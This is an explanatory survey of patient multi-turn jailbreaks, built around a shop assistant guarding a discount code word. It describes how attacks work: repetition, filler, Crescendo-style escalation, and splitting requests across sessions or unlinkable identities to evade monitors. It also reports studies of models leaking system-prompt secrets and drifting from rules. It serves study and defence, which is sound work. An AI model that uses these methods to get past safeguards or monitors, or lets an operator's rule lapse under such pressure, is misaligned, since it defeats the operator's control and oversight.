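# Patient Multi-Turn Attacks on Language Models

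## How a chat model keeps a rule through a conversation

A large language model is a program that continues text. Given a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), it computes a probability for every possible next token. The software around it picks one, adds it to the sequence and repeats the process. Companies that build chat assistants on such models restrict what the assistants may output. For example, a bank's assistant should not disclose another customer's balance, and a general assistant should not explain how to build a weapon. A jailbreak is an input, or a whole conversation, that makes a model produce output it should refuse to produce. A patient attack is a jailbreak attempt spread over many messages, and it succeeds if the restriction fails even once.

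Patience and distraction describe human behaviour, and research papers mostly use other terms. *SoK* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the attacks, uses the term multi-turn jailbreaks. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses two more. Instruction drift is a decline in how well replies follow the operator's instructions as a conversation gets longer, and attention decay is a fall in the weight the model's internal computation gives to those instructions.

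Most of what follows uses a harmless example, a shop that runs a chat assistant. As the operator, the shop writes a system prompt, a block of instructions that comes before every conversation. It contains the opening hours, the returns policy and a code word for staff discounts, with an order never to reveal that word. A customer's message and the assistant's reply together make one turn. (Li, Liu and colleagues call each single message a turn and the pair a round, so their eight rounds are eight turns here.) If the assistant reveals the code word, the conversation was a jailbreak. Some researchers reserve that term for harmful content and call a leaked secret "system prompt leakage", but in both cases a user's text has overridden a restriction.

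### What the model receives at each turn

When the customer sends a fifth message, the shop's software hands the model one long text. In the notation of Li, Liu and colleagues it looks like this, with s for the system prompt, a for the customer's messages and b for the replies:

[s, a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, a₃, b₃, a₄, b₄, a₅]

From this the model generates b₅. The software appends the reply, waits for a₆, and submits the whole text again, now one turn longer.

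Anthropic's and OpenAI's documentation describes the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes an interface that is stateless by default, so the developer sends the full conversation history with every request. The developer can even write the assistant's earlier replies by hand, and the model has no record of its own to check them against. OpenAI likewise calls each request "independent and stateless". Both companies also offer to store the conversation on their servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but this doesn't give the model a memory. OpenAI still bills all the earlier tokens in a stored chain as input for each new response. Caching makes those tokens cheaper by letting a provider reuse work on the unchanged opening of a text. Anthropic's *Context windows* explains that cached tokens still count toward the context window, the limited stretch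 of text that a model can draw on for a reply.

So the shop's rule exists only in the text. At turn 40 the model receives it in the same words and the same position as at turn 1. Nothing runs between turns, and only added text changes the model's input. A customer who waits until tomorrow to send the next message therefore gives the model the same input as one who sends it at once, unless the software adds a date.

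A children's game shows how much hangs on the text. Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, asked chat models to host hangman, where the host silently picks a word and answers guesses about its letters. They proved that an agent whose replies depend only on the visible conversation cannot do this properly. Suppose two words both fit everything on the page so far. The rules demand a different answer for each, yet the agent has the same input in both cases and therefore the same probabilities for its reply. It cannot be faithful to a word that it wrote down nowhere. The shop's assistant escapes this trouble because the operator did write the code word down. (Baldelli and colleagues describe interfaces that discard a model's hidden reasoning after each turn. Anthropic's recent models keep it by default, but as more text in the context window.)

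Sometimes the rule does go missing because of how the software around the model handles the conversation. Some chat interfaces drop the oldest text when the context window fills up, and a technique called compaction replaces earlier parts of a conversation with a summary. Whether the operator's rule survives intact depends on how the operator has configured the system. A developer can also lose the rule by oversight. OpenAI's *Compact a response* warns that instructions sent with one response do not carry over when the developer continues from that response by its identifier. A shop that forgot to resend them would have an assistant with no rule from the second turn on.

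Outside such cases the rule remains available to the model, but the reply may still not follow it. *Lost with a Map* (Dokme and Heck, 2026) studied eight models on dialogues in which a user asks for something, such as a restaurant, and later changes one of the requirements. In these models a later token cannot revise the internal representation of an earlier one. After the change, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activations could still recover the old value at the place where the user first stated it, with an accuracy of 87 to 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Both the old and new values continued to influence the model's behaviour. Dokme and Heck attribute many of the errors to the later steps, in which the model has to select the requirement that currently applies and carry it through to the output.

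In the shop example, a customer's claim that the rule no longer applies cannot delete the rule. Both remain in the text the model processes, and its computation determines which one it follows. Models break earlier rules more often as conversations get longer, even without an attacker. *StateWise* (2026) reports that a model's obedience to earlier constraints fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. Attention decay is one proposed cause.

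### Where a restriction can live

The shop could try to protect its code word through the model's training, the system prompt, or a filter outside the model.

A trained refusal is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that are set during training and don't change during a conversation. But each reply depends on both the weights and the whole text of the conversation, so the model can refuse a final request after one history and comply with the same request after another. The attacks that Li, Wulianghai and colleagues survey work only through the conversation, without changing the model or its training data.

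A rule in the system prompt is more exposed because its wording stays the same while the text around it grows, and the customer writes much of that text. The model receives labels that mark which passages come from the operator and which from the user, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) stress in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions; nothing in the architecture separates a command from an ordinary message. Developers train models to rank the operator above the user, a property that researchers call the instruction hierarchy, but this learned behavior can fail. The shop's rule therefore also depends on whatever tendency the model learned in training to put the system prompt above a customer's wishes.

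Serpa and colleagues tested a close version of the code-word example on 363 models from a commercial catalogue. Each model had a random string of 16 characters in its system prompt and an instruction to protect it. An AI agent, steered by a human researcher, then tried to get the model to reveal the string, and succeeded with 296. Of the rest, 50 were still pending and the researchers had discarded 17, so the study doesn't show that any model is safe. The result may also overstate the risk, because one leak was enough to count, the catalogue includes cheap and niche models that few shops would pick, and models may protect a meaningless string less carefully than a password labelled as one. Still, a rule that fails at least once in four fifths of a catalogue is poor protection for a secret. Serpa and colleagues advise developers to keep secrets out of system prompts and to enforce critical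 behaviour outside the model. The security organisation OWASP had already warned, in *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, against treating the system prompt as a secret or as a security control.

An outside filter could be a few lines of code that compare every outgoing reply with the code word and block a match. The length of the conversation doesn't affect such a filter, because it checks only the current reply and not what the customer typed before. But it misses anything short of an exact match. In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal it and asked for a short story. The word never appeared in any story, so an exact-match filter would have passed them all. Yet a second model, shown two stories and asked which one went with a given secret, chose correctly up to 79 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent by chance, because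 the secret had influenced the setting and imagery.

More ambitious filters inspect meaning, and how well they work depends on how much of the conversation they cover. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues use the word "monitor" for a safety mechanism that a deployed system can apply in practice, and distinguish monitors that inspect a single turn, a whole session, or several linked sessions. An attacker cannot use a long conversation to change a single-turn monitor's rules, but can spread a request over enough turns that none looks wrong on its own. A language model that monitors the full transcript is, like the chat model, processing text that the attacker wrote.

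### When an attack counts as a success

Researchers who test restrictions need a judge, a person or a model that decides whether an output breaks the restriction. For the code word, a string comparison is enough. Harmful advice has no such simple test, and the choice of judge can affect the results more than anything else does. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested eight attacks on three small open models. One attack, which put requests into rarely used languages, succeeded 96.0 per cent of the time according to a judge that checked only that stock refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7 per cent of the time according to a model that also graded how specific and convincing the answer was. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 replies the researchers reviewed had only translated the request back into English.

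The usual summary figure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts that the judge counts as having obtained the restricted output under a stated budget. If testers hold 200 conversations with the shop's assistant, each of at most 20 turns, and the assistant says the word in 30 of them, the ASR is 15 per cent at a budget of 20 turns. The ASR is close to useless without the budget. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) examines a comparison between an attack with 392 tries per request and a baseline with one. If each try has a 1 per cent chance of success, 392 tries give a 98 per cent chance of at least one success, with no improvement in the attack. In a multi-turn setting, a larger budget also allows more searching among possible conversations, so *MT-JailBench* (2026) recommends that testers control and report budgets.

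Li, Wulianghai and colleagues put the success condition in symbols. Let N be the largest number of turns allowed, and let sₜ be the judge's score for the output at turn t, measured against the attacker's objective. Let τ be the score that counts as a success. The attack succeeds if

there is some turn t ≤ N with sₜ ≥ τ.

For the shop, sₜ is 1 if the reply contains the code word and 0 otherwise, and τ is 1. The defender needs sₜ < τ at every turn from 1 to N. If the assistant refuses on 19 of 20 turns but reveals the word on the other, the attacker still succeeds.

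How much this matters depends on the per-turn failure rate, the chance hₜ that the restriction fails at turn t if it has held until then. The probability that the attack succeeds within N turns is

1 − (1 − h₁) × (1 − h₂) × … × (1 − h_N).

This holds whether or not the turns are independent, because each hₜ is already conditional on the earlier turns. In the simplest case, where the rate stays at 1 per cent throughout, the attack has about a 10 per cent chance of succeeding within 10 turns and about a 60 per cent chance within 90. Nguyen and colleagues also give the 60 per cent figure, for independent tries. To keep the total risk over 90 turns at 5 per cent, the shop would need an assistant that fails about once in 1,750 turns. These numbers are not forecasts, because real attackers adapt and real requests differ in difficulty.

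The assistant in this calculation is no more likely to reveal the word at turn 90 than at turn 1, yet over the whole conversation it reveals it more often than not. A success rate that climbs with the number of turns therefore does not by itself show that the rule has weakened. If the assistant were becoming distracted, the per-turn chance hₜ would rise.

*SEMA-Auto* (2026), which presents an automated multi-turn attacker, scores only the last turn instead of using the any-turn count, arguing that counting every turn gives one attack many chances and that the count means nothing without a turn budget. Last-turn scoring is reasonable for ranking attackers, but it suits the shop badly, because a code word revealed at turn 7 has leaked no matter what the attacker had planned for turn 10. *SEMA-Auto* grants that the any-turn count measures the risk to a model under repeated trials, which is the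 risk an operator has to worry about.

Nguyen and colleagues also measured the effect of repetition alone. They sent Llama 2-7B, an older open model, 50 harmful requests in their original wording. With one try each, the stricter judge counted no successes. With 100 tries each, at an ordinary randomness setting, it counted successes on half of the requests. Every try began from an empty conversation, so no rule could have faded over a long transcript.

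## What an attacker can do with many turns

A customer who stays in one conversation with the shop's assistant has more options than one who starts a new conversation for each attempt, because the model generates each reply from the whole conversation so far. The customer can repeat a refused request, fill the conversation with unrelated text, approach the request in small steps, or split it into parts that look harmless. Real attacks often combine these methods, but they are worth distinguishing because each puts different text in front of the model at the decisive turn, and a check on that turn is more likely to catch some methods than others.

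### Repeating a refused request

The customer asks for the code word, is refused, and keeps rewording the request until a reply reveals it. At the decisive turn, the model receives the system prompt, the earlier requests and refusals, and one more plain request. Because the request is explicit, it is easier for a check on that turn to catch. But even a small failure rate adds up over many rewordings, for both the check and the model, and a single turn doesn't show how many attempts came before it.

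Refusals that accumulate in the transcript also make later requests more or less likely to succeed, depending on the model. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine commercial models on requests for a negative opinion about some class of institution. The models first received an exaggerated request designed to be refused, and then a modest one. Anthropic's Opus 5 answered the modest request 29.3 per cent of the time when it came alone and 65.8 per cent when it followed the exaggerated one. For Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7 per cent to 1.7 per cent.

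Jordan's user makes a smaller request after the first, which is not quite repetition, and an opinion about institutions is a mild request. No model became significantly more compliant when Jordan used requests that the models had refused in public benchmarks. Still, a retry within a conversation is clearly not an independent attempt with the same chance of success. The constant 1 per cent failure rate in the earlier arithmetic may be too low for one model and too high for another.

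### Filling the conversation with unrelated matter

The customer chats for thirty turns about delivery times and the weather, or pastes in long articles, and then asks for the code word outright. A long stretch of unrelated text now separates the rule at the start from the request at the end. If the request succeeds after failing at turn 1, the cause must be how the model handles long texts. A check that covers only the last message excludes the filler, so it should work as well as it did at turn 1.

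It does worse when the filler comes after the request. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) tests both arrangements on AgentHarm, a collection of tasks for models that use tools. Filler before the task imitates a context window full of past interactions. Filler after the task imitates a user who adds material once the task is set, so the most recent text is innocuous and the request is much earlier in the context.

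Filler can also separate the pieces of a request. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) describes a benchmark that scatters fragments of a harmful request through unrelated documents and ends with a question that doesn't reveal the aim. A check on that question alone would find nothing harmful. The benchmark covers 100 harmful requests under four reasoning conditions, each with no filler, with 16,000 tokens and with 64,000. The version without filler contains the same fragments and final question, so comparing results across lengths shows the effect of the surrounding text.

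Harmless talk does not always make a model more likely to comply, though. In another arm of the experiment, Jordan asked one factual question on the same topic before the real request, and the models answered it. Compliance with the real request then fell in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 percentage points. A single added turn is weak evidence about thirty-turn conversations, but the result is evidence against the idea that any friendly preamble helps an attacker.

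### Moving by small steps

The customer asks how staff discounts work, then how a cashier checks them, then what the cashier listens for, building each question on the last reply. By the decisive turn, the model has written part of the conversation itself, and the next disclosure goes only slightly beyond the previous one. The last message may be a few words that refer to an earlier reply without naming the subject, so that message alone contains almost nothing to check.

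*How Microsoft discovers and mitigates evolving attacks against AI guardrails* (2024) describes a multi-turn attack that Microsoft's researchers found. No prompt was a threat on its own, and keywords were not enough to detect the harm. Microsoft's fix included giving its filters the whole prior conversation.

A longer experiment shows that a model's replies can become less safe even as the user's messages look safer. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had each of three open models converse with a second copy of itself, which played a user pursuing a harmful aim. An automatic classifier judged 85 to 100 per cent of first replies safe, 38 to 61 per cent of sixth replies, and 15 to 44 per cent of 51st replies (depth 101 in the paper, which counts single messages). Meanwhile, the share of the simulated user's messages that the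 same classifier judged safe generally rose, and stayed near or above half for most of the later conversation.

Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the conversation history drives the decline, rather than a more effective adversary. The classifier's labels alone don't establish that, because a message that looks safe may work better than one that doesn't. Salmani and Lewis concede that such a message can still pursue the harmful aim indirectly. The conversations also continued after the first unsafe reply, so the later figures include replies that follow an earlier unsafe one and are not per-turn failure rates. The study covers only two harmful prompts and one judge. Still, the divergence is a problem for a defender who checks single messages.

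Some attacks of this type end in an explicit request, which can be easier to detect with a check that reads only the final message. In *Automating Deception*, Kumarappan and Mujoo (2025) built 1,500 five-turn conversations and sent each final message twice, once after the preceding turns and once alone. For requests about illegal activities, the attack success rate on GPT-4o Mini was 33.5 per cent with the history and 0.7 per cent without it. The history didn't help the attacker on Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.2 per cent with it, 1.3 without), and for offensive content it lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 73.8 per cent to 66.0. All of these models are now old. Kumarappan and Mujoo propose that a safety system should re-read the final message without its history, which is nearly the opposite of Microsoft's remedy. Each remedy suits the attack its proposers studied. Removing the history makes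 an explicit final request easier to detect, but it also removes the evidence when the final message only refers back to earlier turns.

### Dividing the request into harmless-looking parts

The customer asks in separate turns how many letters the code word has, which letter comes first and what it rhymes with, and then works out the word, even though no reply contains it. This is a decomposition attack, which *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines as one where the user splits a harmful aim into a sequence of requests that achieve it together, though none can do so alone.

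The shop's secret is a weak illustration because every question still mentions the word. Larger tasks are easier to split into parts that look harmless. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents 253 harmful tasks for AI agents, each split into three to nine parts, with a mean of six. Three guard models, which are trained to flag harmful text, classified the parts one at a time without the parent task. On average, they labelled between 96.5 and 97.3 per cent of the parts benign. The parts were designed to look benign, so this result mostly confirms that the design worked. It doesn't measure how often a real attacker could split a task this neatly.

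With this method, there may be no decisive turn. The last request is only one part of the task, so a check on it can work perfectly and still let it pass. If all the parts are in one conversation, the model at least receives the earlier ones along with the latest, but an attacker can prevent this by opening a new session for each part. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that such an attacker can also use identities that the provider cannot connect and combine the answers elsewhere. The monitor in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) essentially always catches a divided task inside one context, but only about 20 per cent of tasks spread over several accounts.

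### Which of these is waiting?

Only repetition can really be described as waiting for a lapse, because the customer keeps asking for the same thing and needs one reply to go wrong. Filling is better described as distraction, because the customer supplies the distracting text and then makes an ordinary request.

An attacker who moves by small steps steers the conversation by reading each reply and choosing the next message accordingly. The number of turns depends on the route and can be small. Microsoft says its researchers' attack usually succeeded in fewer than ten. Dividing a request also takes active planning, but it doesn't depend on a lapse, because each reply may be one that the operator would have allowed on its own. The definition of a patient attack as one that needs the restriction to fail once therefore fits dividing badly, unless the restriction covers what a user can assemble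 from many replies.

### Crescendo and its successors

The attack Microsoft described is Crescendo, the best-known method of gradual escalation. Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024) introduced this jailbreak in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*. The attacker sends ordinary, readable messages, starting with a general question and using the model's own replies to move towards the restricted output. They compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique in psychology, where a person who has agreed to a small request becomes more likely to agree to a larger one. They attribute its success to models' tendency to follow patterns and attend to recent text, especially text the models generated themselves.

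Crescendo's inventors compare it with an earlier multi-turn attack, the Contextual Interaction Attack, but Crescendo stood out for the breadth of its results. Working by hand, with at most four attempts per task, they tried ten tasks on seven chat systems and report success in 69 of the 70 combinations. In two of those, a separate output filter reacted, and they confirmed the success by running the model without the filter. When a model refused a question, they usually edited the question and resubmitted it, and otherwise started a new chat. Either way, the refusal dropped out of the transcript. The best-known example of steering therefore also involves a good deal of retrying, and the 69 successes don't show how much steering and retrying each contributed.

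The same paper automates the attack with a program called Crescendomation. Given a task and access to a target model, the program uses a second language model to write the questions and gives that model feedback on whether the target refused and how close the reply came to completing the task. Russinovich and colleagues published the work at the USENIX Security conference in 2025, and their program became part of PyRIT, Microsoft's open toolkit for testing AI systems. Researchers still use it as a standard attack. For example, *PsychoPass* (2026) runs it from PyRIT with a limit of eight turns.

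The attack methods that followed Crescendo involve more planning, and *THRD* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes four of them. ActorAttack looks for different routes to the same aim. RACE recasts a harmful question as a series of reasoning tasks. Tempest explores many continuations of a conversation at once in a tree and tracks small concessions. X-Teaming uses several cooperating agents to plan, improve and verify an attack.

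It is harder to tell than the papers suggest whether each generation of attacks beats the last. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, does not compare the published success rates of multi-turn attacks, because the studies differ in their tasks, turn limits, target versions, judges and stopping rules. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues compared three attackers under common conditions, using X-Teaming's framework and a fixed budget of seven turns. The first attacker had a single fixed plan, the second chose among plans by a numerical score, and the third used a language model to reason about the whole conversation. The attack success rate rose from each attacker to the next on all four target models, going from 27 to 34 to 47 per cent on Gemini 3.1 Flash. The attackers also differed in their other resources, so the gain can't be attributed to adaptive planning alone.

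### Forty-five methods under four headings

The survey by Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, whose search ended on 10 August 2026, sorts 45 attack methods by where the attacker organises the harmful aim. It covers only methods that involve at least two messages and the model's replies, or that coordinate several conversations, so a single prompt containing an invented dialogue did not count.

Their headings come from a general description of an attack. The attacker has a target T, a strategy σₜ and a history Hₜ of messages and replies. At each turn the attacker

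1. updates the strategy, choosing σₜ in the light of σₜ₋₁ and Hₜ₋₁;
2. writes a message qₜ in the light of T, Hₜ₋₁ and σₜ;
3. receives the reply rₜ and adds the pair (qₜ, rₜ) to the history;
4. extracts an output Oₜ from the history, which the judge scores against T.

In dialogue escalation, the attacker pursues the aim through the messages qₜ, and in strategy refinement, through the updates to σₜ. In branching, the attacker runs several related histories and uses what they learn from one to guide the others, as a customer might by trying different continuations of the same chat. In session splitting, the attacker divides T into parts and gives each part its own session. The judge scores an extracted output rather than just the latest reply because the assembled Oₜ can reach the threshold for success even if no single reply does.

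| Heading | What the attacker organises | Methods with this label | What a monitor generally has to observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue escalation | The content and order of messages | 40 | One whole session |
| Strategy refinement | The plan and its revisions | 32 | One whole session |
| Branching trajectories | Several related conversations | 8 | Linked branches |
| Splitting across sessions | Parts of the aim in isolated sessions | 3 | Linked sessions |

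The labels add up to more than 45 because a method can have several. Crescendo and 27 other methods, for instance, count as both escalation and refinement. Two reviewers labeled the methods independently, agreed on 40 of the 45, and settled the other five by discussion.

The survey's headings don't exactly match the four uses of turns. Moving by small steps falls under dialogue escalation, as does dividing a request within one conversation. Dividing a request across conversations falls under session splitting. Plain repetition and unrelated filler have no heading. Li, Wulianghai and colleagues regard a multi-turn jailbreak as different in kind from repeating or rephrasing one malicious request. They use retrying only as a baseline, and in their tests it was far less effective than escalation. So the survey catalogues ways of steering a model, and it omits waiting partly because of how multi-turn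 jailbreaks are defined.

Li, Wulianghai and colleagues conclude that defences that check single turns are "structurally insufficient". Their method-by-method coding is a little less sweeping, because it includes six methods that a single turn can expose, along with 28 whose aim becomes visible only across a session and 11 that require linked sessions or branches. They determined the required scope for branching and splitting by analysis because they found no implementations suited to their controlled experiments.

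An experiment by Ma and colleagues suggests that a defence can stop a search without recognising it, if the messages on each branch are suspicious enough by themselves. They applied two defences designed for single requests, PROACT and SAGE, separately at every turn of attacks on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. X-Teaming, which the survey codes as visible within one session, still succeeded on 63.5 per cent of one set of harmful requests against PROACT and 86.2 per cent against SAGE. Tempest, which supposedly can be detected only by looking across branches, fell from 84.3 per cent without a defence to 2.6 per cent against PROACT and 4.9 per cent against SAGE. Results on a second small model followed the same pattern.

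## Why a rule loses force as the conversation grows

The shop's rule is still in the text, word for word, at turn 40, but models break such rules more often late in a conversation than early on. At least three things can go wrong. Dilution happens when the rule has less influence on the model's computation because the conversation contains more other text. Outweighing happens when something specific in the conversation, such as the model's own recent replies, makes the next reply less likely to follow the rule. Removal happens when the software around the model shortens the conversation and the rule is cut from the text. Much of the evidence consists of counts of broken rules, and researchers can't tell the three apart from counts alone.

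### How attention weight works

Chat models are transformers, a design whose components include attention heads. While the model computes the next token, each head draws information from all the tokens so far, and it draws more from some than from others. It first gives every token a score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. If the text is t tokens long and zₜⱼ is the score of token j, that token's weight is

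αₜⱼ = exp(zₜⱼ) / [exp(zₜ₁) + exp(zₜ₂) + … + exp(zₜₜ)].

An attention head computes a query qₜ from the latest token and a key kⱼ from token j, each a list of d numbers. The score for token j is their scaled dot product, zₜⱼ = qₜ · kⱼ / √d. Tokens with higher scores contribute more to the head's output.

To track the system prompt, Li, Liu and colleagues add up the weights of its tokens. If the system prompt takes up the first m tokens, then

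π(t) = αₜ₁ + αₜ₂ + … + αₜₘ.

Attention decay is a fall in π(t) over the conversation.

An invented example shows what length alone can do. Suppose the shop's system prompt has 200 tokens and, in some head, each of them scores 3 points higher than every other token. Since exp(3) is about 20.1, each prompt token gets about 20 times the weight of any other token. When the conversation contains 200 other tokens, the prompt holds

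200 × 20.1 / (200 × 20.1 + 200) ≈ 95 per cent

of the weight. When it contains 7,800 other tokens, the prompt holds about 34 per cent. Each prompt token still outweighs any other token by twenty to one, but there are now far more of the others. To keep 95 per cent at that length, the score advantage would have to grow from 3 to about 6.7.

A weight of 34 per cent doesn't mean that the model follows the rule a third of the time, because a model has many heads, their scores change with the text, and later layers process the heads' output. π(t) also covers the whole system prompt, so for the shop it includes the weight on the opening hours and on the instruction to keep the code word secret.

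### The 2024 drift experiment

Li, Liu and colleagues measured drift in an experiment that papers on the subject still cite. They had two copies of the same chatbot talk to each other, one playing the user, and gave each its own system prompt. They wrote 100 system prompts of five kinds, which set things like a language, a character, an answer format or a fact to memorise. They then ran 200 conversations of eight turns, pairing the prompts at random.

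To test the assistant at a given turn, the researchers replaced the user's message at that turn in the recorded conversation with a fixed probe question and had the assistant answer again. A short program scored the answer from 0 to 1. For example, if the system prompt said to always reply in French, the probe question was about what tourists do in London, and the program estimated the probability that the answer was in French. The probes never entered the original conversation, so a test at turn 3 could not affect the result at turn 4.

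Even without an attacker, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its system prompt less and less over eight turns, and GPT-3.5's adherence fell by a smaller amount, about 10 per cent.

The LLaMA model also began to follow its conversation partner's instructions, even though it received only the messages the partner wrote under them. For example, an assistant might turn cheerful because its partner was instructed to be cheerful. Newer models behave similarly. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had different models debate each other and found that they took on each other's habits, some much more readily than others.

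Recent models still drift. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) instructed GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 to play a student with ADHD who tells a friend about the school day. In 200 of the conversations, each 14 turns long, the researchers did nothing to keep the model in character. Four judge models rated the symptoms shown in every two turns on a scale from 0 to 54. Ratings started at about 26 or 27, fell steeply at first, then kept dropping by about 2.4 points every two turns and had not levelled off by the end.

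A persona is a much looser instruction than a ban on one word. Ratings could also fall without any lapse, because a student who has already described a symptom may have no reason to mention it again. The four models that played the student also served as the judges. In other settings, the decline may eventually stop. Leins and colleagues cite work by Dongre and colleagues (2025) in which divergence levelled off, and suggest that in conversations about a task, the user's requests may keep bringing the goal back into the text.

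### Drops between turns

Li, Liu and colleagues also tracked π(t) through 12 conversations and plotted it for one head of LLaMA2-7B, a smaller model of the same family. The weight stayed nearly level while the assistant wrote a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next.

Simple dilution predicts a different curve, in which every added token lowers the prompt's share of attention a little, no matter who wrote it. In the invented example, a 200-token reply by the assistant would lower that share from 95 to 91 per cent. In the attention head that Li, Liu and colleagues plotted, the assistant's own words barely lowered it.

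Their explanation is geometric. A model represents each token as a vector, an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions, and in practice these arrows tend to lie in a narrow cone. Li, Liu and colleagues prove, for a simplified transformer, that if the system prompt's arrows lie in such a cone, the tokens the model then generates stay in or close to it. The model's replies therefore add hardly any new directions. The user's messages can add new ones because they may concern another topic or be in another language, so the cone that holds the whole conversation widens with them. The system prompt's cone makes up a shrinking share of this wider cone, and the researchers treat that share as a counterpart of π(t).

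On this account, a customer who asks only about opening hours and returns should weaken the shop's prompt less than one who moves on to astronomy. But the account is incomplete. The simplified transformer lacks some of the layers of a real one, and the proof assumes that the attention heads never push an arrow out of the cone. As Li, Liu and colleagues point out, it also compares the sizes of the cones without tracking how the tokens are spread inside them. The account offers a reason for the steps in the curve but doesn't predict their size.

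Training makes some difference. The researchers compared LLaMA2-7B with its chat version, which Meta had trained further on human feedback. The chat version gave the system prompt a larger share of the weight, but that share still fell as the conversation went on.

### Does attention decay cause the drift?

The 2024 experiment doesn't settle whether the change in attention causes the drift, and Li, Liu and colleagues say their observation shows "merely the co-occurrence" of the two. The evidence for a link is weaker than that phrase suggests, because the drift scores come from the 70B model and GPT-3.5, while the attention curve comes from one head of the 7B model. Many other things also change as a conversation gets longer. For example, the partner's style takes up more of the text, and the assistant has more of its own replies to imitate.

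A better test changes the attention weights without changing the text. Li, Liu and colleagues did this with split-softmax, a method that raises the weight on the system prompt, and the model followed its instructions better. Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026), in *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, tried a related change that gives the instruction 60 per cent of the weight however long the conversation is. Averaged over conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns, the rate at which Gemma2 27B, an open model from Google, followed its instruction rose from 46 to 83 per cent. The rate for the smaller Gemma 7B fell from 57 to 41 per cent, mainly because it evaded the questions more often.

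So the weight on an instruction does influence whether some models follow it, but this does not prove that the natural fall in weight causes the drift. Extra weight on the rule might compensate for some other fault, just as turning up the volume helps a listener whether the speaker is quiet or the room is noisy. To prove the cause, an experiment would have to hold π(t) at its first-turn level, no higher, and check whether the drift disappears.

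### When other text outweighs the rule

The main experiment by Robinette and colleagues suggests that dilution is not the whole explanation. They tested four open models, Gemma 7B, Gemma2 27B and two sizes of Llama 3, in conversations of up to 50 turns filled with quiz questions or small talk. The user's first message set one of 28 rules. One is almost the shop's rule: the password is "green", and the assistant must never use that word. A later test question is about the colour of grass.

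Robinette and colleagues wrote the assistant's earlier replies into the conversation history. In one version every earlier reply obeyed the rule, in another every reply broke it, and in a third the replies were whatever the source material contained. All four models followed the rule most often when the earlier replies had all obeyed it, and far less often when those replies had all broken it. The researchers also varied whether the rule appeared in every user message, only in the first, or not at all, but this had a smaller effect than the behaviour of the earlier replies. The two small models even kept following a rule that appeared nowhere in the text, as long as the earlier replies had followed it.

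A rule repeated in every message, including the last one, is both recent and frequent. If dilution were the main problem, this repetition should have mattered more than the example set by the earlier replies. Repetition did matter, particularly in the two larger models, and every model did best when the earlier replies were well behaved and every message included a rule. But the models also continued the pattern of the earlier replies, and a bad pattern could override a plainly stated rule.

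Some rules can be broken a little at a time. If the shop's assistant has been told not to discuss staff discounts but explains in general how they work, that reply becomes part of the pattern for the next one. An attacker who moves in small steps builds up a history of such violations. This history makes no difference when the rule protects a secret that a single reply can give away, because the secret is already out by then.

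Length affected some rules much more than others. In one test, the earlier replies obeyed the rule up to a single lapse five turns before the final question. Gemma2 27B's compliance with style rules, such as answering in bullet points, fell from 84 per cent in conversations of 10 turns to 2 per cent in conversations of 50. Its compliance with security and alignment rules, most of them bans on certain words or letters, fell only from 65 to 58 per cent. Compliance with the bans looks steadier partly because half of the test questions were harmless and often unlikely to bring up a banned word anyway. Gemma 7B showed no decline with length in this test. These models are fairly old, and the rules were in user messages, so the figures may not apply to a system prompt in a current model.

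A model can also fail to follow an instruction that it can still repeat. *Can Language Models Follow Multiple Turns of Entangled Instructions?* (2025) tested this by having models reproduce instructions from earlier in the conversation. The match was perfect on a standard measure of word overlap in 61 per cent of cases, and most of the others were close. The paper therefore attributes the models' poorer results to trouble with tracking and following the instructions. In one of its examples, an early instruction says to keep private information secret, a later one encourages a detailed answer, and most of the attention weight falls on the later one. This is nearly the same as the shop's situation, though one example can't show how common the problem is.

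The competing influence can also come from outside the conversation. Patel, Wang and Fan (2025), in *Deficient Executive Control in Transformer Attention*, borrowed the Stroop task from psychology, in which people name the ink colour of printed colour words. If the word "red" is in blue ink, the right answer is blue, but the habit of reading gets in the way. *Stroop Test Exposes Inherent LLM Flaw*, a Neuroscience News account of the later journal version, reports that GPT-4o's accuracy on such mismatched words fell from 91 per cent on lists of 5 words to 57 per cent on lists of 10 and 15 per cent on lists of 40. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy held steady up to 20 words but dropped to 24 per cent at 40. The account reports similar results for GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5.

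Long lists alone did little harm. The models read the words almost perfectly at any list length, and their accuracy stayed excellent when each word matched its ink color. They failed when the list was long and the instruction also went against the habit of reading. Patel and colleagues conclude that transformers lack a way to strengthen control as interference grows. However, accuracy figures don't measure how the models distributed attention, and results from word lists may not apply to conversations.

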